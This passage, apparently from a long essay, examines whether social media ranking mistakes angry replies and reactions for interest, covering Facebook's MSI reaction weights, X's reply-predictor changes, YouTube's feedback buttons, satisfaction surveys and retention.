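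Anger can also be useful because it draws attention to injustice and pushes people to act against it. A feed without any infuriating posts would keep the nurse from hearing about the cuts. People whose rights are under threat have particular reason to know what their opponents are planning. Filters can also hide posts that condemn abuse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups quoted abuse to condemn it, and moderators or software mistook their posts for hate speech.

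Others monitor material they don't believe. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe earlier research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable content entirely, while others wanted to see the misinformation their friends and family see so that they could talk to them about it. A daughter who reads her father's favourite conspiracy page every Sunday may hate reading it but still have good reasons to do so.

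These are good reasons to see some hostile posts, but not always to see more of them after each reaction. In *Don't Feed It*, an August 2026 essay, a trans writer describes replying to an anti-trans post about women's basketball on Meta's Threads. The writer had always thought such replies were for other people reading the comments. Muting and blocking are invisible, and "replying is the only thing that actually feels like doing something". For days afterwards, the writer's feed showed little but similar posts by strangers.

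The writer replied for a reason many people would endorse, but did not want the posts that followed. A person can want to answer a post without wanting another one like it, just as a resident who objects at a planning meeting isn't asking for more planning applications. A system that counts the reply as interest in similar posts makes an error, even if the anger was entirely justified.

The writer later came to doubt that years of replies had changed anything, but still expected to keep replying. We can't tell from one essay how common this is, but it shows that a person can endorse their anger and still regret how the feed uses it. The value of outrage therefore doesn't by itself justify ranking by replies.

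Rathje and Van Bavel similarly argue that paying attention to threats helped people survive, but constant news of distant threats is probably not much use to anyone. A reader may learn something important from the first post about a proposed law, but probably won't from the twentieth angry post about it.

### Whether correcting for behaviour is paternalistic

Adults are entitled to spend an evening arguing with strangers. If a platform decides that their clicks don't reflect what they really want, it replaces their judgement with its own, and "what you would want on reflection" can become an excuse for giving people whatever the company or the government approves of. The majority in the opinion survey thought that moral outrage shouldn't spread, but a platform that acted on this view could suppress a protest movement as well as insults.

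Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, because someone at the company decided how much a reply should count, and the user had no say in it. Reducing that weight doesn't take away anything the user chose, but it does change what the user sees. People who enjoyed the arguments could fairly complain if they had no way to get them back.

Letting people set their own limits answers the objection more fully. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that lets X users move posts up or down according to 78 values. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full list could describe what they wanted more precisely than those with a shorter one. The daughter and the person who wants no misinformation at all could choose opposite settings.

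However, many people never open a settings menu. One participant interviewed by Kim and colleagues complained that platforms hide their existing controls. The default ranking will therefore determine what most people see, and the platform can't avoid choosing one. User control also has risks. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could become "value echo chambers". He also guessed, without data, that many people who stopped to think about it would ask for a diverse feed.

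### Telling endorsed anger from regretted anger

The objections leave room for three different cases, which need different measurements.

| Case | Example | Measurement that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed anger | The nurse is furious about the cuts and glad she heard of them | Ask about the particular post a day later, and see whether the person leaves a free filter switched off |
| Regretted anger | A man argues with a stranger for an hour and wishes he hadn't | Ask the same question a day later, and see whether the person will pay for a filter that starts tomorrow |
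| Anger welcome in small amounts | A woman wants to know what her opponents are saying, but not all day | Randomly vary the number of hostile posts and ask about the whole feed |

Waiting a day matters because people may judge a post differently while they are still angry. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found that when they used Twitter, their outrage (a combination of anger, disgust and repulsion) was 0.19 SD above their own usual level. This doesn't prove that Twitter caused the outrage, because people may also open Twitter when they are already outraged. Asking the same people the next morning whether they were glad to have seen what outraged them would begin to separate endorsed anger from regretted anger.

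It would help to ask users separately whether they were glad they replied to a post and whether they wanted more posts like it. *Don't Feed It* is by someone who might have said yes to the first question at the time but would surely have said no to the second.

To apply Allcott and colleagues' method to anger, researchers could offer people a filter that hides hostile posts and can't be switched off on impulse. People who paid for it would show that they expected to be tempted by those posts and wanted to resist. The amount they paid would probably understate the problem, because people are only partly aware of their own habits. In the phone experiment, the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day.

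Researchers can also test which reactions people endorse by letting them try a calmer feed. Rathje and Van Bavel describe field experiments in which people unfollowed hyper-partisan influencers. The participants became less hostile to the other party and felt better about their feeds, and they didn't engage any less. This is some of the better evidence that people regret some of their angry reactions, because the participants had tried both feeds and had once chosen to follow the influencers. But they could also have felt better because the posts they lost were repetitive or dull.

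Ratings of single posts can't detect anger that people want only in small amounts. Suppose the first hostile post of the day is worth 3 to a reader because it tells her something, the second is worth 2, and each further one is worth 1 less than the last. Her total benefit then changes as follows:

| Hostile posts in a day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the latest post | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
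| Total benefit | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −4 |

A user might say yes when researchers show her one hostile post and ask whether she wants it. If the feed applies that answer to every similar post and shows her eight, she could end up worse off than if she had seen none, even though she answered honestly and didn't lose self-control. To detect this effect, an experiment would have to show some people three hostile posts a day and others eight, then ask both groups about their feeds as a whole.

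One of the young adults who designed feeds for Kim and colleagues allowed entertaining posts but stopped at "throwing insults back and forth; that's where I draw the line". Some participants also weighed the mix of the whole feed, which tools that score each post separately can't easily do. Kolluri and colleagues left "diversity of content" out of their list of values because nobody can see it in a single post. Nor can a single post show how many angry posts are in the feed, so a reader who wants three a day could only ask such a tool to rank all angry posts higher or all of them lower.

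## Platform documents and changes to ranking

A platform can change the weight of one signal for all its users and measure the effect, which no outside researcher can do. Companies seldom publish the results. Some of Facebook's became public only because Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021, as Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues recount in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. People whose job was to find harm wrote many of the documents, so the collection probably contains more about failures than about changes that worked.

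### Five points for an angry face

In February 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. They became important to ranking two years later, when the company introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook gave points for each interaction a post produced and ordered the feed to raise the total. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the point values for the first half of 2018.

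| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Any emoji reaction, including angry | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the same figures except for RSVPs, which it puts at 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "you are a complete idiot" would earn 30 points. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers, so the same insult from a stranger would still earn 9 points.

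To choose the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts had been given extra likes or comments to predict how much more the people who wrote them would post. Both methods measure what an interaction is worth to the people exchanging it. A friend's comment on a photo of a new bookshelf may well encourage more photos, but someone who comments under a party's post about abortion doesn't necessarily want to see more of them. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook didn't appear to have asked people about the content of posts or comments at all.

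One employee raised the problem before the launch, according to a 2021 news report on Canal Meio. The employee compared a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes, with one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary", which would get angry faces. If the first post got 20 likes and the second got 20 angry faces, the first would earn 20 points and the second 100. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

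When a user asked for a dislike button, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied, "You can use the angry face." A company researcher pointed out in December 2019 that Facebook was then giving an angry face four times the weight of a like when choosing what else to show the person who clicked it. Users who followed Zuckerberg's advice would therefore have seen more of the kind of post they were trying to reject.

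This is the clearest documented case of a platform mistaking anger for interest, at least for people who pressed the angry button under posts they disliked. Others were glad to have the news and pressed it because the events made them angry. Facebook's staff didn't know how the two groups compared. In April 2019 one employee proposed a study of "who is an angry engager on Facebook, and why are they doing it?"

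### Cutting the weight to zero

Facebook lowered the weight of the angry face in steps. The table combines Metz's figures with Canal Meio's.

| When | Angry | Haha, wow and sad | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before the autumn | 1.5 | Apparently 1.5 | Apparently 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In January 2020 the company still chose to treat all reactions alike. A researcher explained that colleagues were wary of "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". By July, staff had found that angry and haha reactions were very common on misinformation and toxic posts, and proposed giving the angry face no weight. They had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public, so the final weight of zero is not purely an estimate of what an angry face means.

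Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report, says company data scientists found that after the change users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and were as active on Facebook as before. If so, the company had been promoting this material without gaining any activity from it. That fits Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, which moved hostile posts down and found no significant change in use. It fits less well with Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, in which people spent less time on the platforms when toxic posts were hidden.

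The published accounts don't give the size of the improvements. At about the same time, Facebook also gave the love reaction more weight than the others and planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

The angry face was also the least used reaction. The Cato Institute objects to the popular account of the five-point weight because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as the angry face, so love did far more to promote posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* likewise accuses the Post of misinforming readers about the weights. Cato's objection is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a reward. The low use of the angry face may also help explain why activity held steady when the company stopped rewarding it.

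But a rare signal can still matter a great deal for the posts that attract it. Suppose one post gets 100 likes and 100 angry reactions, and another gets 100 likes and 100 love reactions. If a like counts for 1 point and each of the other reactions for 1.5, both posts score 250. With the new weights, the first post's score falls to 100 and the second's rises to 300.

The more haha reactions a post about politics or public affairs received, the less its viewers also considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Haha was the most common reaction to such posts, and it still kept a weight of 1. The people who chose haha may not have been the ones who gave poor ratings, but amusement was evidently a poor guide to what viewers as a whole thought of a post.

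Facebook had also been trying to correct its ranking by halving the scores of posts that its software classified as bad. This failed for a few posts with scores as high as a billion, because half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

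### Comments, reshares and the people who wrote for them

In Facebook's ranking, comments and reshares could earn six times as many points as an angry-face reaction, and the company's data scientists blamed the heavy weight on reshares for amplifying angry voices. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race.

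Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change in ranking. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

These are the most direct accounts of the feedback loop between ranking and creators, but the sources had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13 per cent, and politicians could use the algorithm to excuse their own insults. Still, the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

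In November 2018, a company researcher also found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This correlation doesn't show whether the clicks or the negative comments came first. Negative comments may make people curious about the argument, but a link that more people open is also more likely to annoy somebody.

Another part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", raised a post if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post about vaccines could rise in a woman's feed because her friends' friends were likely to fight about it, even if she would scroll past. The ranking would then treat other people's interest as hers, as may have happened on Bluesky. In early tests, reducing this signal for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook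 made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition would have blocked some of the most useful corrections, because MSI counted angry comments as meaningful interactions. Any change that prevented many of those comments would lower MSI, even if everyone involved was glad to avoid the argument.

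*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook proposal, outlined a month-long test of three limits on reshares in most of the countries that staff considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Each limit would have its own test group, so that staff could see which one best reduced inflammatory posts.

Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in 2021 that MSI was meant to favour posts that inspire interactions between family and friends, and that the company kept refining the formula. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to anyone who blames the ranking for those divisions, but it doesn't address whether the weights misread users' anger. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president who oversaw content ranking, came closer to conceding that they did. He said the company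 had decided that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook was by then expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### X's boost for friends' posts

In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to make people's posts more visible to mutuals (people who follow each other). In a post that 9to5Mac reproduces, he wrote that the ranking had been missing data about mutuals. Friends therefore appeared less often in people's replies, which made the reply section feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they're fixing it)* points out that Bier didn't explain how the data had gone missing. If he was right about the effect, some of the fighting on X came from putting strangers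 together rather than from mistaking anger for interest.

On 18 August Bier responded to the study that compared X's feed with people's values. He called the reply predictor "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait", according to 404 Media. He wrote that in July X had given this predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

The boost moves provocative posts down the feed only by raising friends' posts above them. Suppose X expects a user to reply to 4 per cent of a stranger's provocations and 1 per cent of a friend's holiday photos. At five points per reply, a provocation scores 0.20 and a photo 0.05. Multiplying the photo's score by 15 raises it to 0.75, above the provocation. A user with many friends who post would then see much less ragebait near the top of the feed. A user who follows only newspapers and football clubs would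 see about as much as before.

The boost is also the same for angry and pleased replies. If a friend posts a political rant that the user has a 4 per cent chance of answering, the rant gets 3 points, four times as many as the photo. X assumes that people usually welcome exchanges with friends, whatever the mood. Facebook made a similar assumption in 2018 when it cut the points for strangers to 0.3 of their value, and the outrage still spread, though X's factor of 15 favours friends much more strongly.

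Bier's admission that X knew angry replies were producing ragebait is good evidence that the error happened, because it reflected badly on the company and Bier was in a position to know. The claimed reduction is less trustworthy, because it flatters the company and Bier didn't define ragebait or give figures for it. X also announced its tweak for mutuals in the same month, so it's unclear whether the reduction and the tweak were one change or two.

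A real drop of 90 per cent should be easy to detect, since ragebait that had made up 10 per cent of a feed would now make up 1 per cent. No outside measurement seems to have appeared. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says "My feed suggests otherwise", but that is one reporter's impression. Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining analysis of a platform's code with audits of what its users see. Researchers could check the code for the boost and use repeated audits to see whether people's feeds changed when it arrived.

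X has kept adjusting how it treats replies. In Mick's reading of the December code, a predicted reply between mutuals is worth 20 points, or about 28 likes. Since November, X has also had labels for posts that push people to reply, and according to its documentation, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of those posts. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force but couldn't confirm it. The labels may not cover posts that provoke replies without asking for them, such as a stranger's sneer at somebody's home town.

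Another measure in X's code addresses the problem more directly, but X has it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern labelled "negativity" in the code. In Rathje and Van Bavel's review, hostile tweets got fewer likes per retweet than others, which offers some support for the rule. But people also repost flood warnings without liking them, so the rule would need exceptions.

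### What "not interested" buttons achieve

According to Mick's record, X raised its weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, the first two times by exactly 10 per cent. But the weight applies to a predicted rejection, so a large penalty helps only if the prediction is accurate.

Rejection is hard to predict because it is so rare, as YouTube's engineers found with dislikes on Shorts. In the model by Chang and colleagues, the part that considered how well a video suited the user scored only 0.0035 out of a possible 1 for predicting dislikes. The part that ignored this and relied on the user's general tendency to press dislike scored the same.

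YouTube's buttons also had limited effects when people did use them. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky (2022), in Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, analysed recommendations to 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, and pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards.

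| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos that users in the control group saw, users whose button sent "not interested" saw 89. The two most effective kinds of feedback were also the most specific. One blocks recommendations from a channel, and the other removes the evidence that the user was interested, which helps anyone who watched a crash video to the end and regretted it.

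YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. YouTube has a point, since a viewer who rejects one gory clip from a war may still want news of the war, and software can't determine which of two videos he objects to by judging them similar. But he may instead object to all such clips, and a single button doesn't let him specify that.

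### Surveys that train a predictor

A platform doesn't need a survey answer about every post if it can predict the answers. Meta asks some Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their replies to make predictions about other posts. In a simplified form, the new score is

score = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ + w_s × P(worth your time)

where w_s is the weight of the predicted survey answer. Suppose an infuriating post scores 0.30 on engagement, with a 20 per cent chance that the user would call it worth the time, and a friend's recipe scores 0.10, with an 80 per cent chance. If w_s is 0.2, the infuriating post still leads by 0.34 to 0.26. At 0.5 the recipe leads by 0.50 to 0.40. The survey therefore supplies the information about value that clicks and replies lack, but the company still decides how much it counts.

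People who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 5,000 light users, of whom 90 per cent are satisfied, and 5,000 heavy users, of whom 50 per cent are satisfied. If 3 per cent of the light users and 1 per cent of the heavy users reply, the platform gets 150 answers from light users and 50 from heavy ones. Of these 200 answers, 80 per cent are favourable, although only 70 per cent of all the users surveyed are satisfied.

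Engineers can correct this by predicting how likely each person is to answer and weighting each answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer from a heavy user then counts three times as much as one from a light user, which brings the estimate back to 70 per cent. Chang and colleagues cite *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2020), which found that modelling people's likelihood of responding improved estimates of satisfaction. The correction fails if the heavy users who reply are happier than those who don't. This could happen because someone in the middle of an argument is probably among the least likely to stop for a survey.

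Chang and colleagues avoid a related mistake by leaving missing answers out of training, so that not answering doesn't count as dissatisfaction. They also cite two industry papers from 2025. In *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback*, Lv and colleagues found that training directly on surveys can reveal interests that watch time, likes and shares miss. In *Unified Survey Modeling to Limit Negative User Experiences in Recommendation Systems*, Yu and colleagues predict both satisfaction and bad experiences on a working platform.

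A survey's usefulness also depends on what it asks. In 2017, Facebook surveyed 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they valued, and it ended up giving an angry reaction five points in its ranking. "Was this post worth your time?" is a much more useful question for ranking, and "Do you want more posts like this?" would be even more useful.

### Whether people come back

Platforms care a great deal about retention, or whether users keep returning over weeks or months. In theory, this could lead them to correct for anger, because people who regret their evenings on a platform may eventually leave. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a day-long workshop with experts from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention.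 They also found that adding other signals, such as measures of quality and surveys about individual posts, can increase it further.

Both findings can be true if engagement is a useful but incomplete measure of what people value. The first finding is also a serious objection to the view that feeds mostly serve impulses people regret, since such a feed ought to drive users away. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation that a Facebook employee gave in May 2018, called "Is Ranking Good?" The answer was "Probably", and the employee added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

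Cunningham and colleagues also report that few people use the controls platforms give them, but that the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and measures of quality. This supports using these rare choices to train predictions for everyone else. They also found that ranking changes can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge by Stray and colleagues later fitted this pattern, with tiny changes in people's experience and none in well-being. Chang and colleagues' result on YouTube is more encouraging, because they increased viewer enjoyment without harming the other measures the company watches. But their experiment was too short to show whether viewers stayed longer in the end.

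Retention is also a coarse signal. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 6,000 in a month, and the platform learns only whether that person is still around. It can use this to compare two complete rankings, but it can hardly work out which posts made the difference. Chang and colleagues cite one attempt to do so, *Not All Impressions Are Created Equal* (Wang et al., 2025), which draws on the psychological finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. An enraging post could easily be the most intense moment of a visit, so a model of this kind would also need to distinguish good moments from bad ones.

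People may keep returning to a feed that they think has got worse. In Facebook's tests in August 2018, MSI mostly improved the number of people who used the platform each day. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. A company that judged the change only by daily users would have considered it a success at the time. The surveys alone can't show that MSI caused the decline, because other things changed on Facebook that year. The gain in daily users also didn't last, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.
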